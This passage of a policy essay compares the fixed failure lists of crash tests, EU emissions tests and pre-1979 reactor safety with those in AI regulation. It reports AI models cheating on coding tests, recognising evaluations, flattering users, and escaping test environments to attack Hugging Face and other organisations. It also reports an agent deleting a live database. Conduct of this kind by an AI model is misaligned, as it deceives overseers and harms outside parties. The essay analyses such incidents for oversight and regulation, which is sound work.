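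Carmakers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had the top rating, "good", for the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a "good" rating. Three would have been "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor".

The results show that passengers missed much of the improvement that drivers got, but seven models are a small sample, and the results don't show that passengers were worse off than before 2012. The institute had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. This was reasonable, since every moving car has a driver and many have no front passenger. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and ten of the first 13 midsize cars it tested earned a "good" rating.

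The narrow test did more good than harm, largely because the institute checked the other side of the car within four years and could change its ratings without a legislature's approval.

### Emissions in the laboratory and on the road

The European Union took much longer to correct its test for carbon dioxide. For decades it measured new cars on the New European Driving Cycle, a laboratory programme of about 20 minutes with gentle acceleration and long steady stretches. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, compared the official figures with the fuel that drivers and company fleets used. Its *From Laboratory to Road* reports put the average gap at about 9 per cent for cars sold in 2001 and about 42 per cent for those sold in 2015.

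Over the same period, the official average for new cars fell from about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre to about 120. Adding the gap gives a rough idea of emissions on the road:

| | 2001 | 2015 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official average (g/km) | 170 | 120 | 29% |
| Estimated average on the road (g/km) | 185 | 170 | 8% |

Cars became cleaner, but by only about a quarter of the official improvement. Carmakers could create much of the difference without cheating. They could prepare test cars favourably within the permitted tolerances, and they could fit technology that saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. Stop-start systems, for example, switch off the engine when the car is standing still, which it is for much of the old test cycle.

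The ICCT noted that the gap widened faster after about 2008. By then several countries had begun to tax cars by their official emissions, and the EU was introducing binding limits for carmakers. This is close to the evidence critics of codification need, because the measure became less reliable as more money and legal obligations depended on it. But it doesn't separate the effect of the limits from that of the taxes, and the gap was already growing before either was introduced.

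A new laboratory cycle, longer and faster than the old one, applied to new types of car from September 2017 and to nearly all new cars a year later. The EU introduced road tests at about the same time, but these limit nitrogen oxides and particles, not carbon dioxide, so the improvement for carbon dioxide came from the new cycle. Part of that improvement was later lost. The ICCT estimated that the gap between official and real-world emissions for German cars grew from about 8 per cent in 2018 to 14 per cent in 2022. New cars in the EU now carry meters that record their fuel consumption, so officials can follow the gap without relying on volunteers' fuel records.

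### Where AI benchmarks are similar

Developers know a published benchmark in advance and can prepare for it, as carmakers could for the old driving cycle. Performance can also fall short in conditions close to those tested, as it did for front passengers and, in the Systemic Risk Index, for models that did well on the published questions but worse in realistic working situations.

Who controls the testing also matters. The insurers' institute runs its own crash tests and decides which side of the car to hit. New York employers choose their auditors, and AI developers often choose and run their own tests, which makes selective reporting easier.

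AI regulators also have no check as simple as comparing a car's official fuel consumption with its fuel receipts. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool can't see how it treated everyone else, and a person who believes a model's false answer may never find out. Developers hold most of the records of how people use their models. An official text that names a benchmark should therefore also require regular comparisons between benchmark results and a sample of ordinary use chosen by someone other than the developer. Otherwise, a gap as large as the one in European car emissions could grow for years before anyone outside the company measured it.

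## How new failure modes fall outside the list

The old European driving cycle measured carbon dioxide badly, but it did measure it. For some AI failures, officials require no measurement at all. This can happen in three situations:

- No category exists, so nobody has to look for the failure and there is no heading to report it under.
- People file the failure under a category meant for something else, and apply the wrong remedy.
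- The right category exists, but it has no indicator to measure it by or no duty to act on it.

Critics of official lists of failure modes mostly focus on missing categories, which editors can fix by adding entries. Adding an entry does not help when a failure is already named but has no test.

### Five failures and when officials named them

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described two of the five failures below when the most advanced agents mostly played games. It used the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that was the fastest way to clean, which is a harmful side effect. If its reward depended on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision, which the paper called "reward hacking". Today's coding agents do something similar when they cheat on their tests.

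The other three came from work on language models. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views back, a form of sycophancy. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) considered a model that could tell a safety test from real use, and so could behave well in the test and badly after release.

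Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, used 6,000 examples to train GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. A company that adapts a model for one narrow job will usually test it on that job, and those tests would not reveal this behavior.

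The table gives dates for all five. It includes laws, guidance and official letters, but not government-commissioned scientific reports, because nobody has to comply with those. The lags are upper limits, since a more obscure official text may have used a term earlier.

| Failure | Early research | First serious case | Early official text that names it | Lag after the research | Lag after the case |
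|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | December 2022 | April 2025: OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users | December 2025: letter from US state attorneys general to AI companies | 3 years | 8 months |
| Cheating on tasks | June 2016 | February 2025: Anthropic reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code only to pass the tests | No entry in NIST's profile or the EU's Code | Over 10 years, still open | 22 months, still open |
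| Recognising a test | September 2023 | March 2025: Apollo Research reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognises alignment tests | July 2025: the EU's Code | 22 months | 4 months |
| Misalignment spreading from narrow training | February 2025 | November 2025: Anthropic finds it in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks | No entry in NIST's profile or the EU's Code | 22 months, still open | 13 months, still open |
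| Agents taking uninstructed actions | June 2016 | July 2025: a coding agent from the company Replit deletes a customer's live database | June 2024: recital 110 of the AI Act | 8 years | Named 13 months before the case |

It is fairer to measure regulators' lag from the first serious case of a failure than from the early research, which makes officials look slower than they were. In 2016 nobody could have written a useful rule about coding agents from an example about a robot and a vase. The lag after the first serious case varies a great deal. Within months of the first good evidence that models can recognize tests, the EU's drafters had listed a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated among the possible sources of systemic risk. Cheating still has no separate entry, although the idea is much older.

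Cheating is also easy to misclassify. When an agent rewrites a test so that its broken program passes, the company may record a software bug if it notices. Otherwise it will record a success, and the agent will look more "valid and reliable" than before.

Sycophancy is hard to classify for a different reason. The closest match among NIST's twelve risks is human-AI configuration, which covers effects on the user, namely over-reliance and "emotional entanglement" with a system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the April 2025 case to training. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Warning users not to trust a chatbot too much would not have fixed this training problem.

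OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. But none of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy, and their results looked fine, so it released the new version. No binding list of failure modes applied to the release, so an official list can't be blamed. But the episode shows that a failure can be well known inside a company and still reach the public if nobody has to measure it.

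### When a model recognises the test

Test recognition is a harder problem than sycophancy or cheating, because it weakens the evidence about everything else. A model that considers it might be under evaluation won't necessarily behave differently. Still, a cautious tester would want to know how the model behaves when the thought doesn't occur to it. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no bad behaviour, but the model considers in 960 of them that it might be under evaluation. If all 1,000 are good evidence about ordinary use, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below 0.3 per cent. If only the 40 scenarios without any suspicion count, the limit rises to about 7 per cent:

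1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

The same clean result then rules out far less. The 40 scenarios may also be unusual, so even 7 per cent could be too optimistic.

The Code names test recognition and asks signatories to guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests, but it sets no threshold for test recognition. One developer's model could suspect a test in nearly every scenario and a competitor's in one out of ten, without either exceeding a limit.

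### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models and datasets (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It had also told the police, before it knew who or what was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

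Booth describes the breach as serious but with limited immediate consequences, and reports that observers called it the first real case of loss of control. In 2024, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face had criticised the EU's draft Code for including loss of control, which Jernite considered poorly defined and speculative, though it was hard to call it speculative after July 2026.

Other companies had similar incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), Google and Meta also reported models that had left test environments and reached real organisations. Many of the developers' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over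 the summer. That range is a guess, but its width suggests that the companies had not been watching closely enough to count them.

Hugging Face at first had good reason to classify the event as an ordinary cyberattack, and that was the right category for its own defences. But it would have been a poor category for preventing a repeat, because investigators of a cyberattack look for an attacker with a motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published in late August 2026, covers security, misalignment, reward hacking and difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way out. So the event involved at least two of the failures in the table, cheating and uninstructed action.

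The incident also involved two of the Code's four mandatory risks, because the models produced an example of loss of control while taking a test for cyber offence. A developer that assesses each listed risk separately could easily overlook the chance that a test for one will trigger another.

### A definition three months later

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named this kind of event an "SI control incident". SI is the US government's new term for AI. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines it as an incident in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to define the task or keep humans in charge. It counts even if nobody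 outside the company notices any effect.

The agencies then distinguish the new category, control incidents, from the older category of cybersecurity incidents. An SI system is "the source of a control incident", they write, whereas a system or information is "the target of a cybersecurity incident". An incident can be both, as at Hugging Face, but an agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making unauthorized payments.

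An action is "uninstructed" here if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent leaks files because an attacker hid instructions in a web page, the agencies count the leak as instructed and don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition therefore covers the gap in NIST's 2024 profile, which included attacks on agents but had no entry for an agent that exceeds its instructions when no attacker is involved.

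The boundary soon became less clear. In a press release of 20 October, the NSA described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". This differs from the definition it had just helped to write:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident (NIST's existing definition) | Control incident (joint definition) | Control incident (NSA's press release) |
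|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal breaks into a company's servers without using AI | Yes | No | No |
| An agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions and leaks files | Yes | No, because the action was instructed | Yes, because the user didn't intend it |
| An agent breaks into another company on its own initiative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment without authority | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
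| An agent tampers with its own test results inside the laboratory | Possibly | Yes, if the action is significant | Doubtful, because nothing happens outside |

Most security teams will presumably follow the document itself rather than the press release, but a company that trained its staff on the press release's shorter wording might ignore tampering in its own laboratory. The joint definition is better for finding problems early, because an agent that interferes with its own test may later interfere with something more important.

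The agencies list ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They recommend that companies limit what an agent can reach, be able to stop it quickly, notify the government and share information with the public. They also recommend that companies set their own criteria for severity, because the agencies leave a common severity score for future work. The new category has a name and a careful definition but no shared indicator, and companies are not required to follow any of the practices.

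Three months is quick for an official text, but others had described the problem earlier. A year before the attack on Hugging Face, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had defined loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, had also warned that existing incident-response frameworks did not adequately address "uncontrollable abnormal behavior". NIST's 2024 profile had excluded "speculative risks", and it seems to have taken a real attack for US guidance to define loss of control.

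### Whether a name led to tests or duties

Some official lists were ahead of events, which is the best evidence against the blind-spot argument. Recital 110 mentions issues of control, and the Code makes loss of control one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. NIST named emotional entanglement in July 2024, nine months before OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT overly flattering.

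NIST's voluntary profile listed emotional entanglement but attached no measure or duty to it. In October 2025, 15 months after the profile, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company. The lawsuit and the publicity seem much more likely than the profile to have prompted the change.

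Developers had a legal duty covering loss of control, and it had some effect. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. The Office has asked developers about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. A regulator with no legal duty to cite would have had trouble demanding answers so soon.

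The duty did not prevent the incidents, and it may not apply to them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation raises questions about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the research exemption excludes testing from the Act, and Article 2 does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use, and that requirement would have little effect on development if accidents in testing could never count. The wording supports both readings, so a court may have to decide.

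### What EU incident reporting would record

A reporting duty can catch failures missing from a list, provided the duty doesn't depend on that list. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

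The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, not by what went wrong. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An unnamed failure qualifies as easily as a famous one. But a failure that has not yet harmed anyone doesn't qualify at all:

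| Failure | Would a developer have to report it? | What would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Only after serious harm | Whether flattery contributed, for instance by encouraging a patient to stop taking medicine |
| Cheating on tasks | Rarely | Whether the faulty work caused serious harm, such as damage to property |
| Recognising a test | No | The model has only made the test less informative |
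| Misalignment spreading from narrow training | Not if researchers find it before release | Whether a released model causes serious harm |
| Agents taking uninstructed actions | Sometimes | How serious the damage is, and whether the exemption for testing applies |

The Code improves on this for companies that sign it. Signatories must track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life, not only after release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve the model, a category that fits the attack on Hugging Face far better than the Act's four outcomes do.

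Developers have had less help in deciding how serious an incident must be before they have to report it. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) explains the reporting duty for high-risk systems but not the one for general-purpose models. The Commission did publish a reporting template for general-purpose models in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*), but a company would use it only after deciding to report.

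This uncertainty has already affected incident reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office still knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's headline treats the missing report as a breach of the rules, but the article acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be to require reporting.

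In September 2025, California enacted a law with a more specific list of "critical safety incidents." The list includes loss of control of a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify under that heading. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. This requires no injury, but the deception must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The list includes newer kinds of failure than the EU's definition does, but it could still miss most early examples of them.

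### From incident reports to new categories

Incident reports could tell officials which categories to add, but only if enough of them arrive. Suppose an unlisted failure happens *n* times a year. Developers detect a share *d* of these events, and a share *s* of the detected events is serious enough to report. If officials want to see *k* reports before they add a category, the expected wait in years is:

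*k*/(*n* × *d* × *s*)

How quickly officials receive reports depends heavily on how serious an event must be before companies report it. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 events occur a year, companies detect half of them, and one in 20 of those detected is serious enough to report. Officials would then receive one report a year and wait five years for five reports. If companies also reported the minor events they detected, the wait would fall to three months.

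The October key practices could help here, because they also define a "near-miss" as an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses are much more common than disasters and usually less embarrassing to admit. But too many reports could make the important ones hard to find, and a company that reports honestly may appear worse than one that barely checks for problems.

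Better detection also shortens the wait. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models they test, according to Johnson. If the monitoring system and the tested model share a weakness, *d* could be very low for the failures that nobody has named.

NIST had started work on incident management before the attack on Hugging Face. More than 400 people attended its workshop on 14 May 2026, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). That report covers harms from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. NIST now plans to update SP 800-61, its guideline for cybersecurity incident response and one of the frameworks that Japan AISI had found inadequate. Adding control incidents to that guideline would probably help more than publishing another separate document,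 since security teams already use it.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to the Act's advisory forum on 16 November. The review will not reveal much about models that recognise when they are being tested, because this recognition harms nobody by itself and so produces no incident to report. Officials who want to track this failure will have to ask developers for their test records.

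## Reactor safety before Three Mile Island: rules built around the wrong accident

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, already had a detailed list of failures, strong legal powers and reports of relevant incidents, but it had concentrated on the wrong failure.

### The accidents a plant had to survive

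Early regulators could not calculate how likely a reactor accident was. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history of reactor risk assessment, reports that as late as 1965 a contractor put the chance of a catastrophe between one in 10^8 and one in 10^16 a year, a hundred-million-fold range. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, sensibly ignored the estimate.

Regulators relied instead on "design-basis accidents", a set of credible events that they and the designers chose. Regulators judged a plant safe if its equipment could cope with each one. Bartel gives the loss of outside electricity as an example of a credible event, and a meteor strike as one that was possible but not credible.

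Before Three Mile Island, reactor safety rules focused on the sudden, complete break of the largest coolant pipe. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it can melt if the cooling water escapes and emergency pumps don't replace it. An NRC staff paper describes a requirement to analyse breaks of many sizes, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. But engineers tended to assume that a plant able to handle the largest break could handle smaller ones, and analysis, equipment and operator training mostly followed that assumption.

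The assumption was wrong because a small break is a different problem, not just a milder one:

| | Large break | Small break |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of water | Very fast | Slower |
| Pressure in the reactor | Falls quickly | Stays high |
| Pumps needed | Low pressure, high volume | High pressure, low volume |
| Who or what responds | Automatic systems | Operators have a larger part |

### What the 1975 study found

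In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to direct a study of how likely reactor accidents were and how much harm they would do. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400, took about 60 people three years.

The team started with an event such as a leak, then followed each way the safety systems could work or fail until the fuel was safe or melting. To estimate how often a system would fail, they used fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to faulty parts and human errors. They then multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that accident.

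How often a break happens therefore matters as much as how large it is. Suppose a large break happens once in 10,000 years of operation and a small one once in 1,000, and emergency cooling fails in one case out of a hundred for either. Small breaks would then melt ten times as many cores. These figures are illustrative, but Rasmussen's team similarly found that small breaks were much more important than people had thought, and large ones less important. They also found that routine disturbances and human error contributed a good deal of the risk.

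Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent or the analyst allows for what connects them. If two backup pumps each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same maintenance mistake, both will fail together about once in 900. Critics of WASH-1400 thought it did not adequately account for shared causes.

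### Why the study changed so little

The Atomic Energy Commission had wanted a study that would reassure the public, and the executive summary emphasized how small the risk was. It estimated a person's annual chance of dying in an accident at any of 100 reactors as one in five billion, compared with one in two million for lightning.

Experience could not support anything so precise. By then, the industry had run reactors of this type for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly rate of meltdowns per reactor was below about 1.5 per cent.

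Everything below that limit depended on the team's calculations. After complaints in Congress, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone implied.

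In the same review, Lewis and colleagues also warned that small breaks, routine disturbances and human error were important sources of risk, and that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect this. They published the review in September 1978, six months before the accident.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and told its staff to use risk assessment cautiously. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, a former NRC official recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". The caution about the numbers was justified, but regulators also lost some of the study's best advice. They did not need to know the exact chance of a meltdown to spend more time on small leaks.

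### A rehearsal at Davis-Besse

By then, an incident at a real reactor had given a similar warning. On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a valve, cutting off water to one of the steam generators that carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open, according to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*.

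The coolant reached its boiling point within six minutes of the operator shutting down the reactor. The water gauge on the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure, then rose to its maximum even though the plant was losing water. About 25 minutes later, the operator realised that the relief valve was open and stopped the leak by closing a second valve.

The event looked minor because the reactor had been running at only about 9 per cent of full power, so its fuel produced much less heat and the operators had more time. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, saw that it could have been much worse at high power. Because the operators had cut back the emergency cooling too early, the engineer urged the company to send clearer instructions to every plant with its reactors. The company still had not sent them thirteen months later, when the accident happened at Three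 Mile Island, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor.

The NRC also missed its chance. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review of eight investigations into the accident, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important, given its strategy for licensing and designing reactors. The design-basis approach therefore affected both the choice of equipment and which reports officials took seriously.

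### The accident

The accident at Three Mile Island began much as the one at Davis-Besse had, but with the reactor close to full power:

1. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but a maintenance error prevented the backup pumps from delivering water.
2. Pressure rose and the relief valve opened. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.
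3. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.
4. Emergency pumps started automatically. But the pressuriser gauge showed a high water level, so the operators thought that the system had too much water and sharply reduced the emergency flow.
5. About an hour into the accident, the main coolant pumps began to shake because steam was forming in the water. The operators switched them off. The top of the core was soon out of the water, and the fuel overheated and began to melt.
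6. More than two hours after the start, the staff closed the second valve and stopped the leak. Engineers later found that about half of the core had melted.

No instrument showed how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the pressuriser gauge, which was usually a good indicator, including in the accidents that the designers had analysed. But when water escapes through a valve at the top of the pressuriser, steam forming elsewhere can push water up into the tank. The gauge then rises as the reactor empties, which made it dangerous to rely on in this accident. According to an article in a magazine of the American Nuclear Society, the plant's safety analysis did not cover very small breaks, and the small breaks it did cover behaved very differently from a stuck relief valve.

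Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, defends the Three Mile Island operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The evidence supports the claim in his title, though he naturally sympathises with the operators. Their training had emphasised the danger of filling the pressuriser completely, and they tried to avoid doing so.

Rasmussen's team had not foreseen this exact sequence either. They had studied a Westinghouse reactor at another plant, and Bartel notes that their analysis did not include operators misreading a meter and turning off pumps they needed. They had drawn attention to the right kind of accident, which would have been enough to justify better training, but their method did not produce a complete list of accident sequences.

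### What the Kemeny Commission concluded

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. In its October 1979 report, the commission criticised the belief that if a plant could control a large break, nobody needed to worry much about less dramatic accidents. Large breaks happen so fast that machines must respond, whereas slower accidents give people time to help or to make things worse. The commission said the most serious problem was "the preoccupation of everyone with the safety of equipment", which had led the industry and the NRC to neglect the people who ran it.

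In *Supplemental Views*, Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, agreed that small breaks needed more analysis and planning, but wrote that people had already known an accident of this type was possible. That is a fair answer to the charge that nobody had imagined it, but it does little to defend the regulators, who could have acted on what they knew.

### New procedures and a slower change in the rules

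The accident led to changes in operator training, control-room design and emergency planning, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes. The NRC also set up an office to study operating events across all plants, and began to look systematically for "precursors", events that could have damaged a core if a little more had gone wrong. Its records list Davis-Besse as one.

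Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures. The old procedures required operators to identify the accident and then follow the instructions for it. The new ones were based on symptoms, so if the core was losing its cooling, operators had to restore it whether or not they knew the cause. Symptom-based procedures protect a plant against an unlisted accident better than adding another accident to the manual.

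Probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind WASH-1400, also recovered. Analysts using it examine what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, so they can include accidents that no rule mentions. However, the NRC was slow to turn the results into requirements. WASH-1400 had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger in 1975, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using risk assessment more widely to complement the older approach.

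People who wanted fewer rules could also use risk assessment. Bartel reports that an industry programme used it in the early 1980s to argue that severe accidents were too unlikely to need new regulation. Long after Three Mile Island, NRC staff were still considering whether it could justify dropping the largest pipe break from the required analysis. That might have been sensible if it freed money for protection against more likely accidents, but it would also have reduced a safety margin based on uncertain calculations.

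### What the old rules had achieved

The design-basis approach did prevent a much worse outcome. Because regulators had worried about a large break, the reactor stood inside a strong, nearly airtight containment building. The melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and the building contained most of the radioactive material that escaped from the fuel. Some radiation got out, but the NRC reports no detectable health effects on workers or the public.

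The containment building worked even though its designers had mainly planned for a different accident. A protection chosen for a listed failure can therefore help with an unlisted one, provided it limits the damage and doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis. The emergency pumps could have helped too, since they started automatically and had enough water to cool the core, but the operators reduced their flow because they misunderstood what was happening.

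### How much of this applies to AI

The closest parallel is an organisation that trusts its approved checks over contrary evidence, as OpenAI did when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users despite some testers' doubts. Officials could make the same mistake on a larger scale if they treated passing a listed test as proof of safety and treated incident reports as exceptions.

The EU's Code of Practice also resembles the old reactor rules in that its four mandatory risks are dramatic ones, such as biological attacks and loss of control. Their severity is a good reason to put them first, but a serious accident can also start with ordinary faults, which a developer could miss if it studied only the most dramatic scenarios. The Code avoids the reactor engineers' worst assumption by also requiring companies to look for other risks.

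The comparison between reactors and AI is less exact because the technologies differ. In 1975 the United States had about 50 commercial power reactors, all cooled by water and licensed by the same agency, so a lesson from Davis-Besse could have stayed useful at Three Mile Island for decades. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a fault in one model may disappear or change form in the next. Failure rates measured on an old model also predict a new model's failures less reliably than one valve's records predict the failures of another valve of the same design.

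This makes a fixed list riskier for AI, but it makes mistakes easier to correct. A developer can add a test in days, while a power company may have to shut down a plant to change its pipes. The nuclear case shows that more reporting and stronger powers are not enough, because the NRC had both.

Symptom-based procedures may be the most useful thing to borrow. If an agent starts reaching systems outside its task, a developer can cut off its access before investigating whether it is cheating on a test, obeying a hacker or pursuing a goal of its own.

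## Why fix categories at all, and how they can be revised

A general requirement that companies keep people safe is hard to enforce and easy to neglect. Fixed categories of failure help with both problems, even though a developer can cut off a misbehaving agent without knowing what to call the failure. Officials can revise the categories in several ways, though some are slower or narrower than they look.

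### What a fixed list is good for

Customers can compare models only if developers measure the same thing, and NIST's entry on confabulation doesn't ensure that they do. A regulator could solve this by fixing the definition, the questions and the scoring. Even a mediocre test would allow comparison, because it would be the same for every model.

With a list, a company also knows when it has done enough. A start-up with one compliance officer can work through nine named failures, but it can't know when it has finished looking for "any serious risk". Inspectors benefit too, because specific rules are easier to enforce. OSHA needs only an air sample to enforce an exposure limit, but has to prove four things to enforce an employer's general duty.

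A list also lets outsiders see when somebody removes a protection. When the EU's Code of Practice dropped discrimination from its mandatory list, critics could point to the missing entry. The Trump administration had to tell NIST which subjects to delete from its framework. If the framework had said only "manage serious risks", officials could have stopped caring about bias without changing the text, and nobody outside could have shown when that happened.

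Supporters of fixed lists also argue that listed harms get attention that optional ones don't. The Code's treatment of sexual images made without consent is a partial test. It names them among the examples that signatories should consider, but not among the four risks they must always assess. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, signed the Code's safety chapter in 2025. The Record reported that Grok generated millions of such images, starting in late December of that year. The optional entry didn't prevent the harm. A mandatory one might have failed too, since the Commission could not yet enforce the rules and outsiders don't know what xAI's risk assessment contained. EU legislators responded by naming the harm in a ban.

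### The case for technology-neutral wording

The main alternative to a detailed list is technology neutrality, the principle that a law should address what a technology does rather than name the technology. An emissions trading system, for example, puts a price on carbon without prescribing how factories cut emissions. The EU applied the principle to telecommunications in 2002, and those rules worked fairly well as networks changed.

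A technology-neutral rule, such as one against misleading people, covers chatbots, agents and later systems that a rule about "language model output" may miss. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, examined nine policy documents, including the final AI Act, to see whether neutral wording had made the Act more durable. Ojanen found that neutrality was a useful starting point, but that the Act's chances of lasting were considerably improved by its departures from neutrality, especially its specific rules for general-purpose models, which the original list of uses had missed.

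That is a judgement about the Act's scope, since in 2025 nobody could observe how the rules worked in practice. But it shows that specific text can make a law last longer. Neutral wording also reduces legal certainty, and Ojanen notes that it leaves decisions to standards bodies, agencies and courts, which can hide political choices behind technical ones.

Vague duties may also favour companies that can afford to argue about them. Suppose it costs €300,000 in legal fees to establish that a new failure falls outside a broad duty. That is 0.003 per cent of revenue for a developer with €10 billion a year, and 10 per cent for a start-up with €3 million. The start-up will probably either comply with a duty it doesn't have or leave the market. But large companies can also gain from fixed tests if they helped to design them, which was part of Hugging Face's complaint about the Code.

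A list can be both fixed and technology-neutral if it names harms, such as discrimination, rather than components. Such a list keeps most of the advantages above. The tests for each harm still need frequent revision, and the list itself needs revision when a new kind of harm appears.

### Amending the AI Act

Article 7 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission add a use to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, through a "delegated act" rather than a new law. The European Parliament or the Council can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Under Article 112, the Commission must check every year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need changing. From August 2028, it must also consider every four years whether Annex III needs new areas.

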